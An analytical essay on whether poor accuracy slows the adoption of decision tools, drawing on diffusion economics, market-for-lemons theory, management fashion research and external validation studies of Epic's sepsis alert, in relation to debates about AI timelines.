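# Does poor performance slow the adoption of decision tools? Evidence from medicine, policing and the courts, and what it means for AI timelines

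## The assumption and how it can be tested

A decision tool is software that makes, scores or recommends a decision about a person or a case. Hospitals use tools that warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Police departments use tools that suggest where to patrol, and courts use scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again if released before trial. Employers, lenders, insurers and welfare agencies use similar software. Some of it is machine learning, in which a program learns a rule from past examples, and much of it is ordinary statistics.

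Buyers adopted much of this software before anyone outside the vendor had checked how well it worked. That bears on forecasts of AI's effects, which often assume that organisations won't use a system for high-stakes work until it is fit for that work, so poor performance slows adoption and gives everyone some time. If that is right, organisations should have held off using poor decision tools, or at least adopted them more slowly than good ones.

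### Narayanan and Kapoor's claim

The fullest published version of the assumption appears in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to take decades. *AI 2027* forecasts radical change within one decade, and the two groups of writers jointly described their differences in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025).

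Narayanan and Kapoor see "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, and they predict that slow uptake will remain the norm. Their evidence comes from an earlier project, *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which collected 47 applications from 387 reports, articles and web pages. These applications seemed to use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then act on the prediction. Typical examples are scores for criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment.

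Narayanan and Kapoor grant that such applications have proliferated, but write that most run on decades-old statistics, chiefly regression, which computes a weighted sum of a few hand-picked variables. They add that few use random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and none use transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. So in these fields, use lags invention by decades. They give safety as a major reason, since testers find it harder to foresee how a more complex model will fail. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforce many of the resulting limits.

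Besides pointing to regulators, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system must be shown to work on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, which they call a fundamental feature of how organisations adopt technology. Their example is driverless cars, which took over two decades to develop because safety limited how much developers could expand road driving at each stage.

Their more recent work extends the claim to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Summarising *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report tests of agents built on 14 models that three developers released over 18 months. Accuracy rose substantially, but reliability, which includes giving the same answer twice and recognising when an answer is wrong, rose only modestly. They think reliability matters in unsupervised high-stakes work until accuracy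 reaches somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. The further claim that poor reliability will remain a barrier to deployment is a prediction about buyers, whose behaviour the tests did not measure.

Some evidence about buyers supports their view. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) draws on 16 interviews across 12 companies. In four of the companies, staff could do more with agents in experiments than they had put into production, and the recurring obstacle was checking the output. The sample is small and was recruited through professional networks, and the findings rely on participants' own accounts.

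The 47 applications are limited evidence that caution slows adoption. Wang and colleagues collected them to ask whether such tools are legitimate, using sources that included the top 100 *New York Times* search results for "algorithm", papers from one machine learning conference, and descriptions of data science contests. That search finds tools that attracted attention but misses cases where buyers declined a tool. So many of the tools may also use regression for reasons other than caution. Wang and colleagues recount that FICO, the credit-scoring company, found that complex models did only slightly better than simple ones and kept the simple ones because people could interpret them. If the newer method offers almost no gain, its rarity is little evidence of caution. The essay's main example of danger, a sepsis alert from the health-records company Epic, reached hundreds of hospitals before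 outsiders exposed its faults, so it shows late discovery rather than slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor say themselves that more empirical work on the lag would help.

*ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that organisations have already given AI access to consequential decisions, citing its wide use in the US armed forces. It adds that companies in a race have reason to tolerate errors. These are fair points, but examples of access don't settle the matter either, because they don't show how much sooner a better system would have been given access.

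### Adoption, deployment, reliance, diffusion

People on both sides of this argument use "adoption" to mean several things. Here it means a person's or organisation's decision to buy or start using a tool. Deployment is putting the tool into live use on real cases. Reliance is how closely decisions follow the tool's output, and diffusion is the spread of adoption across a field over time. A hospital adopts a sepsis alert when it signs the contract and deploys it when the alert goes live on the wards. If nurses dismiss nearly every warning, reliance is close to zero, but the hospital still counts towards diffusion.

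Mixing these up can make the same facts look like fast or slow adoption. In a 2025 guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that commentators mistake deployment for diffusion. They cite a survey in which a majority of American doctors reported using AI, but that majority includes doctors who use it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

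### Raji and colleagues start from failure

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that "deployed AI systems often do not work." They object that ethicists, lawmakers and even critics of AI worry about bias or misuse but assume that the products work. As evidence, they took a crowdsourced database of more than 800 incidents, selected 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and classified the causes.

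Some tools are meant to do something impossible, such as detect criminality from a face. Others are badly engineered. Idaho, for example, built a formula for disability support after throwing out two-thirds of its records as faulty. Others fail in real use, as when Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face recognition searches. The rest involve false or misleading claims. The startup ScaleFactor, for instance, sold AI bookkeeping that dozens of accountants were mostly doing by hand.

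Raji and colleagues kept only failures, so their 283 cases don't show what share of tools fail, and "often" is their judgement rather than a measured rate. But the cases do show that vendors can repeatedly sell broken tools to states, police forces and landlords, in many fields.

In *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools*, an earlier post for the same newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor describe poor results as the "default state of affairs" when an organisation deploys such a tool. So both camps accept that bad tools get used, and any disagreement between them is about whether poor performance slows adoption.

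### Four premises

Poor performance can slow adoption only if buyers can see how a tool performs, they bear the consequences of its errors, someone has the power to refuse it, and refusal delays its use. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Buyers have trouble judging how well a tool performs. AI as Normal Technology argues that buyers without in-house experts have to take its performance on trust, while buyers with such experts can usually build the tool more easily than buy it. Raji and colleagues describe a case where relying on trust went wrong. In 2015 the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to look for people who had sat English exams on behalf of others, and the software marked 97% of all UK tests as suspicious. The Home Office, which lacked the expertise to validate the results, started cancelling visas.

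Testing a tool before adopting it may not be enough. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a tool whose knowledge has gaps of uneven size. A worker's task is more likely to land in a large gap than a small one, just as someone who turns up at a bus stop at random is more likely to arrive during a long wait. A buyer who looks at a benchmark average misses this. Let R be the tool's reliability on the benchmark, scaled so that 1 is the level at which the tool looks just worth having, and let CV be the standard deviation of the gap sizes divided by their mean. A buyer who adopts the tool at an R of 1 or more does so too early if R is below 1 + CV². If the gaps follow the standard random pattern (a Poisson process), CV is 1, so the tool needs to be twice as reliable as the buyer supposes. This result is theoretical and not based on purchasing data, but it implies that careful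 buyers can also err, and always by adopting too early.

Errors often harm someone other than the buyer. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged over 20,000 people for unemployment fraud, and one of them went bankrupt in the two years before the state cleared him. In the Netherlands, a welfare-fraud algorithm helped the tax authorities wrongly accuse 30,000 parents. The government was eventually fined €3.7 million and the cabinet resigned, but by then the algorithm had been running for over six years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets fail when customers can't judge safety, and look to regulation to make the company bear the consequences. They also note that blame for the harms of a social media feed is very hard to assign, unlike blame for a crash. Most decision tools seem closer to the feed, since a family whose benefits stop may never learn that a score was involved.

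An organisation can refuse a tool only if someone there has both the authority and the confidence to do so. When people in Idaho appealed against the benefits formula, reviewers treated its output as beyond their expertise to question. Vendors and officials say that a human makes the final decision, but this amounts to a power to refuse only if the human sometimes uses it. Toronto officials said it about a tool that predicted when beaches were safe for swimming, and did not answer when asked how often anyone had overruled the tool. Some users don't need an organisation's approval at all. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that an attacker does not have to go through organisational adoption to do harm.

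Finally, a refusal may not delay adoption, because it may come after years of live use or because another buyer may still adopt the tool. Poor results may also not lead to a refusal at all. New York's transit authority went ahead with face recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

### What "performs badly" means

The evidence on decision tools uses a handful of accuracy measures. Take an invented hospital with 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis.

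| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| No alert | 20 | 830 | 850 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool catches, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right, here 30 out of 150, or 20%. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly, here 86%, but a tool that never gave an alert would score 95%. Toronto's beach tool came with a claim of over 90% accuracy, yet the beaches stayed open on most of the days when the water was unsafe.

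AUC is the chance that a tool scores a random true case above a random non-case, with ties counting half. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. If the invented tool gave only "alert" or "no alert", its AUC would be about 0.74, even though four in five of its alerts are false. AUC measures how well a tool ranks people, and does not depend on where the buyer sets the alert threshold or how rare the condition is. At a hospital where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same tool would raise about 125 false alerts for 6 true ones, so fewer than one alert in twenty would be right. This is one reason for external validation, which means testing a tool on data from a different place or period than the data used to build it.

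Wang and colleagues find no consensus for most applications on what counts as an acceptable value for these measures. They cite a study of the hiring tool HireVue that reported AUCs from 0.68 to 0.81 and asserted, without evidence, that anything above 0.60 was fairly good.

How a tool's poor performance bears on the assumption depends partly on whether people know about it. A tool may perform badly by some absolute standard without anyone knowing. Widespread use of such a tool shows that buyers can't see how it performs, but it isn't evidence of what they would do if they could. If a tool is known to perform badly, as in the transit authority's pilot, continued use is much stronger evidence against the assumption. In support of the assumption, Wang and colleagues write that agencies and companies shut down many systems after researchers or journalists published how they performed.

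Or a tool may be worse than what it replaces. A sensible buyer would care most about this comparison, and a tool with poor scores can still be better than the alternative. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which COMPAS, a score that courts use to predict reoffending, was no more accurate than people with little or no criminal justice expertise. That is unimpressive, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is worse than a judge, and a court that wanted cheaper or more consistent decisions might reasonably buy it. Toronto's tool, however, did worse than the daily water test the city already had.

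### What would count as a test

The strong form of the assumption is that organisations don't use unfit tools for high-stakes work. A single unfit tool in wide use is enough to refute it, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't hold this form. The weak form is that poor performance slows adoption. One such tool is very little evidence against this, because a better tool might have spread even faster.

Suppose that 40% of hospitals use an inaccurate sepsis alert five years after its launch. If 80% would have used an accurate alert with the same price, vendor and sales force, poor performance cut uptake in half. If 40% would have used the accurate alert too, performance made no difference. Telling these possibilities apart requires a comparison between accurate and inaccurate tools, and most of the famous cases of failed AI don't have one.

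Slow uptake likewise isn't by itself evidence for the assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their guide that American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology. The cause of the delay isn't a lack of better equipment. Where institutions are slow to adopt good and bad tools alike, improving a tool won't speed up its adoption much.

Researchers can make the missing comparison in several ways, all imperfect. They can compare tools of different measured quality in the same market, although the better tool may also be more expensive or come from a weaker vendor. They can track sales before and after a very negative evaluation, although bad press and lawsuits tend to come in the same months. A change in payment or approval rules is more helpful because it alters one condition while the tool stays the same. If adoption jumps when funding arrives while performance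 stays the same, something other than performance was holding it back. Experiments that show accuracy figures to some buyers and withhold them from others best isolate the effect of evidence, but they more often study stated choices than signed contracts.

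## Why a buyer might adopt a tool that performs badly

One of the best-known economic studies of how new products spread supports the assumption that performance matters. It concerns hybrid corn, seed that breeders make by crossing selected parent strains. American seed companies began selling it on a large scale in the early 1930s, and it yielded more than the open-pollinated seed that farmers had planted before. In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) found that profit explained a good deal of why it spread so much faster in some parts of the United States than in others.

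### Hybrid corn

Almost everywhere, the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to each area:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the share of corn land under hybrid seed in year t, K is the ceiling where the share settles, b is the speed of the rise and a sets when the rise starts. An area takes about four years to go from 12% to 88% of its ceiling if b is 1, and about eight years if b is 0.5. Explaining why areas differed therefore meant explaining three numbers for each area.

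*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), a shorter account in the journal *Science*, explains why farmers switched faster in some areas than in others. Hybrids outyielded the old seed by roughly 15 to 20% nearly everywhere, which adds 7.5 to 10 bushels an acre on land that yields 50 but only 3 or 4 on land that yields 20. Farmers switched fastest where yields were high and where each farm planted many acres of corn, and these two measures accounted for much of the variation in speed. Griliches reasons that a bigger gain gives farmers a stronger reason to act and takes them less time to notice. Profit also explained much of the difference in where adoption levelled off. By 1959 nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt was under hybrid seed, while western Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where yields were low and erratic, had settled at 30 to 60%.

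Griliches later named the rising relative yield of hybrid seed and its falling price as the main forces behind its adoption. The 1960 article also cites Edwin Mansfield's study of diesel locomotives, mining machines and other industrial equipment, which found that relative profit and the size of the initial investment explained most of the variation in how fast each one spread.

The sociologist Everett Rogers reached a compatible view in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the standard text on the subject. Rogers's list of features that speed up adoption includes relative advantage (how much better the new thing seems than the old), trialability (whether people can try it on a small scale) and observability (whether others can see the results). Hybrid corn had all three. Almost all Iowa farmers who adopted it first tried the seed on a small plot, and at harvest they could compare that plot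 with the rest of the field.

Griliches measured the farmer's profit, which tracked the seed's performance because the farmer saw the harvest and owned it. The buyer of a decision tool might neither see its results nor bear the consequences, which limits what the corn study implies for software. An agency's budget may improve after it buys a fraud detector that wrongly accuses people.

The corn study also shows that an outsider can easily mistake a supply problem for caution. Parts of Iowa reached 10% hybrid seed in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach it until after 1948. But southern farmers had few hybrids worth buying until the mid-1940s, because breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each region and seed companies went first to the biggest markets. Areas where hybrids clearly beat the old varieties earlier in local yield tests also tended to reach 10% earlier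 (a rank correlation of 0.93).

Griliches predicted that wherever farmers seemed to be passing up a profitable change, a closer look would show that it was less profitable than it appeared. This prediction is hard to test because an economist can always look for another hidden cost. The same problem arises when someone explains the purchase of a bad tool by pointing to hidden benefits.

### Quality the buyer can't see

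Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that hidden quality can stop people from buying at all, so buyers' inability to tell good tools from bad may not be enough to explain why bad ones sell.

Akerlof's example is used cars. Suppose quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so both could gain from the sale of any car. But buyers can't see quality, so all cars sell at one price, p. Owners will sell only if they value their cars at p or less, which makes the average quality on offer p/2. The average car on offer is therefore worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, which is less than the price. This holds at any price, so no cars are sold.

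Buyers who reasoned like this would be wary of even good decision tools. Adoption would be slow, as the assumption predicts, but a vendor who improved a tool would gain little unless buyers could verify the improvement. Akerlof lists institutions that reduce this problem, such as guarantees, licensing and brand names. Brand names work partly because disappointed customers can stop buying. They may also help explain why hospitals adopted a sepsis alert from the company that already supplied their health record systems, though this is a guess.

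Akerlof's buyers can't judge the quality of a particular car, but they estimate the average correctly. The textbook chapter *Asymmetric Information* describes buyers who overestimate quality, using the example of a weak insect repellent that customers believe is effective. They buy more of it than informed customers would, and if it doesn't repel insects at all, they are paying for something worthless. So hidden errors raise sales only if buyers are also too optimistic.

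Buyers' optimism should fade with use if they find out how good their purchase is. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for purchases whose quality buyers may not discover even after use. A shopper can check clothes before paying and can judge wine by drinking it, but can't easily judge a car repair even afterwards. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) attributes the problem to sellers knowing more than customers about what the customers need. A driver whose car runs again knows that the fault is gone, but not whether a cheaper repair would have fixed it.

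Decision tools can have the same property. When a doctor gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert and the patient stays well, the alert may have caught the disease early or may have been false. A court that detains a defendant because of a high risk score never learns whether that person would have come back for the hearing. Missed cases are easier to see, because the patient gets sick or the defendant doesn't turn up. So a tool that flags too many people may keep its reputation longer than one that flags too few.

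Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite some evidence that expertise protects buyers. In a Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family, though doctors may also differ from their patients in health. In their own model, the market keeps sellers honest if customers are alike, if it is costly to get the diagnosis from one expert and the treatment from another, and if customers can either verify which treatment they received or hold the seller liable for an inadequate one. A software contract that promises delivery but no level of accuracy gives the buyer little power to hold the seller liable for a tool that performs badly.

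### Copying and fashion

Sociologists have focused more on the influence of other organisations. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), DiMaggio and Powell describe three processes that make organisations in the same field so similar: coercive (a government or funder demands the change), mimetic (organisations copy each other) and normative (professions spread common standards). They write that early adopters usually want better results, but that past some threshold "adoption provides legitimacy rather than improves performance". O'Neill, Pouder and Buchholtz quote this passage as their starting point in *Patterns in the Diffusion of Strategies Across Organizations* (1998).

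O'Neill and colleagues ask why companies keep merging and downsizing when the results are so often poor. One of their answers is that a strategy works for the first companies to use it, then spreads to companies in different circumstances, whose managers don't notice the difference. In the same way, a tool can succeed at the hospital that built it and fail elsewhere. They also describe a computer simulation by Abrahamson and Rosenkopf, in which organisations adopt something because many others already have. An innovation can spread this way without succeeding anywhere, and it spreads further when its value is more uncertain, whereas the assumption requires uncertain buyers to wait.

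Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, complained that research on diffusion assumed innovations benefit their adopters, which made it hard to ask when inefficient ones spread or efficient ones fail. Abrahamson (1996), in *Management Fashion*, adds that stakeholders expect managers to be both rational and up to date. When it is hard to tell what works, managers meet this expectation by using techniques that consultants, business schools and the business press currently present as progress.

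Abrahamson's example is the quality circle, a group of workers who meet to discuss how to improve their product. One estimate is that 90% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, adopted quality circles between 1980 and 1982. A later survey found that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that adopted them in the 1980s had dropped them by 1987. These figures don't prove that quality circles failed, because they come from different researchers and companies may drop a technique that works. They do show that nearly all large companies can adopt a technique within about two years, before most of them could have learned whether it suited them. Abrahamson also accepts that managers adopt fashionable techniques partly to solve real problems.

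### Slightly cheaper can be enough

A tool can also spread because it saves a little money. Using a model in which companies assign each task to workers or machines, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue in *Automation and New Tasks* that "so-so technologies", which are just productive enough for companies to adopt, threaten jobs more than "brilliant" ones do. Both kinds displace workers, but a brilliant technology lowers costs so much that the resulting growth creates more demand for labour elsewhere.

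Their subject is wages and employment, and a so-so technology in their sense is still a small improvement for the company that buys it. But their argument implies that a company doesn't need a large gain to replace a person with a machine. If the company also ignores some of the harm caused by the machine's mistakes, the replacement can look worthwhile even when the machine does the job worse than the person.

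Griliches' results suggest that adoption should at least be slow when the gain is small. Acemoglu and Restrepo ask whether a company adopts at all, while Griliches studies how fast a whole region does, so both findings can be true.

### A rule for one buyer

Most of these mechanisms fit into one inequality. A buyer adopts a tool when

B + S − C − s·q·N·L > 0

B is the buyer's benefit from everything other than accuracy, such as staff time saved or a modern image. S is any outside payment that depends on adoption, and C is the cost of the tool. N is the number of decisions, and L is the average loss from one wrong decision. The extra error rate, q, is how many more mistakes per decision the buyer expects the tool to make than the existing method. The buyer bears a share, s, of the resulting losses. The rule is a simplification, and the numbers below are invented.

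Suppose a welfare agency is considering a tool for 10,000 decisions a year. The tool would make two more mistakes per hundred cases than the agency's staff do now, and each mistake costs somebody $5,000. That would mean 200 extra mistakes and $1 million in losses a year. The tool would cost $100,000 a year and save $300,000 in staff time.

| Buyer's situation | s | Believed q | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
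| Bears all the losses and knows the error rate | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | −$800,000 |
| Bears a tenth of the losses | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 | +$100,000 |
| Bears all the losses but believes there are no extra errors | 1 | 0 | 0 | +$200,000 |
| Bears all the losses and receives an outside payment | 1 | 0.02 | $900,000 | +$100,000 |

The tool and the harm it causes are the same in every row, but the agency refuses the tool only in the first. If the agency receives no outside payment and has a correct view of the errors, it breaks even when s is 0.2, because a fifth of $1 million is the $200,000 it gains before counting errors. It will adopt the tool if it expects to bear a smaller share than that.

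Three things can therefore lead a buyer to adopt a tool that performs badly: hidden errors, which lower the buyer's estimate of q; errors borne by others, which lower s; and outside payment, which raises S. The assumption's premises rule out the first two, and the third offsets the buyer's losses. Fashion can affect B, when a tool makes the buyer look modern, and the buyer's estimate of q, when the buyer takes other organisations' purchases as evidence that the tool works.

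Buyers who can't see a tool's errors may also overestimate them and reject the tool. An agency that bears a tenth of the losses and wrongly suspects an extra error rate of 5% calculates a net benefit of −$50,000 under the rule, so it refuses a tool it would have accepted had it known the true rate. Similarly, in Akerlof's model of the used-car market, good cars can go unsold because buyers can't verify their quality.

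The rule can also measure the value of a better tool. If a tool at the same price makes two fewer mistakes per hundred than the staff, so that q is −0.02, the result rises from −$800,000 to +$1.2 million for an agency that bears all the losses, and from +$100,000 to +$300,000 for one that bears a tenth. The second agency still prefers the better tool but would pay at most $200,000 a year extra for it, although the improvement is worth $2 million to everyone together. Vendors selling to such agencies therefore have little reason to invest in accuracy.

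Whether the improvement speeds up adoption depends on whether there are buyers near the break-even point. If s, the share of losses an agency bears, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across agencies, 20% will adopt the bad tool. Halving its extra error rate to 1% raises the break-even s to 0.4 and doubles the share that adopts. If every agency bears less than a fifth of the losses, all of them adopt the bad tool, and halving its extra error rate adds no buyers. So the weak form of the assumption can be true in one market and false in another, even for identical software.

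### Telling the levers apart

Any of the three levers could explain why a bad tool is widely used, so the useful evidence is what happens when one of them changes.

If hidden errors drive adoption, buyers who learn the true error rate should drop the tool or never buy it, and buyers with the expertise to test it should be less keen than others. The Swiss study makes this kind of comparison between doctors and other patients. Information should matter much less where other people bear the losses, because a fully informed agency with an s of 0.1 still adopts. New York's transit authority had ample warning from its face recognition pilot, so one of the other terms probably influenced its decision. Often more than one term matters, as in the Home Office's visa cancellations, where the errors were hidden and s was low because the students bore most of the harm.

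The best evidence that s, the buyer's share of the losses from a tool's mistakes, matters would come from a change in who bears those losses while the same tool stayed on sale. If s matters, adoption should fall when a new law or court ruling makes buyers liable, and it should fall most among those who were previously protected. The relevant share is the one the buyer expects to bear when signing. The fine against the Dutch government over its welfare-fraud algorithm came too late to affect the original decision, though it may have changed what the next buyer expected.

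If outside payment drives adoption, any jump in adoption when the money arrives should be largely limited to organisations that qualify for it. In a parallel from medicine, Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite research in which the frequency of caesarean births relative to normal ones responded to the difference in what health insurance programmes paid for the two. The effect of payment is hard to isolate, though, because a buyer may take a government subsidy as a sign that the government has checked the product. The subsidy then lowers the buyer's estimate of q as well as raising S.

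The inequality is useful only if someone measures B separately. A writer who sees an agency buy a bad tool and concludes from the purchase alone that prestige must have been worth $800,000 to it has not explained the purchase.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats adoption as a single choice that a buyer makes as soon as the sum turns positive. But budgets, training and old computer systems can delay a worthwhile purchase for years. Inertia also keeps bad tools in use once organisations have installed them. If an agency discovers that a tool is losing it $800,000 a year and would cost $2 million to remove, it would need two and a half years to recover the cost of removal. Its managers may decide to wait, particularly if they expect the vendor to fix the problem.

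Politics matters because people within an organisation have different interests. The official who announces a tool may get the credit and move on before the complaints arrive, so that official's s can be close to zero even if the agency's is high. O'Neill and colleagues describe Christine Oliver's work on the opposite case, where organisations that depend on powerful stakeholders resist changes that would hurt those stakeholders. A hospital that depends on its senior doctors may turn down an accurate tool because they dislike it.

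Buyers can also learn about a tool by trying it. If an agency bore all the losses from the welfare tool's extra errors, a 500-case trial would cost it about $50,000, against $1 million for a full year, so a careful buyer might reasonably try a tool it expects to reject. Iowa's farmers ran similar trials on small plots. They could count the bushels at the end of the season, but the agency will learn from its 500 cases only if somebody checks which decisions were wrong.

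## Accuracy studies of tools already in use: sepsis alerts and symptom checkers

Researchers usually can't count a commercial tool's mistakes until someone has bought it. A hospital that installs an alert builds up a record of every score each patient received and what happened to that patient afterwards. Researchers there can then decide which patients had the condition, discard the scores that came too late to help, and measure how well the remaining scores separated patients who fell ill from those who didn't. They can do this for tens of thousands of patients at little cost.

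However, these studies are more likely to cover popular tools, because researchers test what their own hospitals use and an alert that hospitals rejected leaves no scores to study. The studies can therefore show that a weak tool spread before anyone outside the company had tested it, but not whether a better one would have spread faster.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic's records software serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Epic released the first version of its sepsis alert, which runs inside the records software, in 2018. The alert uses information about each hospital patient to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 20 minutes. The model has 50 variables. They include lab results, vital signs, other illnesses and medication orders, according to the director interviewed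 in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert to staff.

Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by June 2021. That month Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which they described as the first independent validation. They examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's hospital system, Michigan Medicine, between December 2018 and October 2019. By their definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

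The alert therefore caught 843 cases among nearly 7,000 stays in which it fired. Only 12% of alerts were right, and staff would have had to check eight patients to find one with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* points out that Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The alert also found few patients whom clinicians had overlooked, only 7% by the researchers' count.

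Epic replied that the researchers had left out the tuning needed before live use. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, a spokesperson said that Michigan's threshold was low, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would spare ward doctors and nurses some false alarms. Michigan's threshold was within the range that Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have caught fewer than the third of cases it caught at Michigan's threshold, and its AUC would still have been 0.63.

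Epic also denied that the model was a secret, saying customers could look up its formula, its inputs and Epic's accuracy figures. Buyers therefore had some information about how the tool performed, but the accuracy figures came from Epic and from health systems that had worked with it, and they were far better than what Michigan found on its own patients.

### Treatment orders and the definition of sepsis

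The model's inputs include medication orders, which can make it look better at detecting sepsis early than it is. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. At 10:20 the model recalculates the patient's score, and the order pushes it over the alert threshold. At 11:00 the patient's test results meet the official definition of sepsis. A researcher who measures the time from the alert to 11:00 will credit the model with 40 minutes of warning, even though the doctor had acted before the alert appeared.

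Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's apparent accuracy came from this. They scored the model three times, with different cut-off points, on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis.

| Scores that count | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
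|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before that point and before staff ordered any relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. Some of the fall was unavoidable, because any model has less data early in a stay. An order is also only a rough sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, since the most common first order was a lactate test, which doctors may request for other reasons. But in 85% of the sepsis stays, staff had ordered something before the patient met the criteria, so an alert that works only after the first order will usually reach people who are already acting.

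Epic and the Michigan researchers also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that hospitals bill inconsistently and that clinicians miss sepsis, so Epic had in effect trained its model to predict when clinicians would recognise the condition. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh also told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides simply used different definitions.

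The definition of sepsis can change a study's results a good deal. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system. They counted 5,832 cases of sepsis under one definition, 3,881 under another and 2,366 under the third. The AUC of Epic's newer model was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively, although its scores were the same each time. That spread of 0.09 is smaller than the gap of at least 0.13 between Epic's figures for the first model and Michigan's, so the definition probably explains some but not all of that gap.

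The original model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. Across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. It did even worse in two county emergency departments in Texas that were still running it in 2023. It caught 14.7% of sepsis cases there, 7.6% of its alerts were correct, and the median warning time was zero minutes (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*).

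### The second version

Epic released a second version in November 2022. The first was a regression formula with the same weights in every hospital. The second combines many decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it, and each health system trains it on its own past patients. It is also trained on a different definition of sepsis, a research standard that requires both a suspected infection and a measured decline in organ function.

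*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. The new model triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently in the background, so both scored the same patients. The new model did better at every site and on every measure. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model. When thresholds were set so that each model caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new model's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old model's.

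Most of its alerts are still false, though. Staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that will begin within 12 hours. The new model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count has come back, so the researchers had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. That is a serious gap for a tool meant to give early warning. Accuracy was lowest at Michigan and at Oregon Health & Science University, the two sites that consist only of a large specialist hospital. And because staff could see the new model's alerts, an alert may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that then counted as evidence of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

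Dutta and colleagues avoided that last problem by running the model for almost six months without showing staff the scores. They also repeated Kamran's test and found no significant loss of accuracy when they counted only scores from before treatment. The exception was under the research standard, where AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. So Epic seems to have largely fixed the leak. But no more than half the alerts were right at any threshold.

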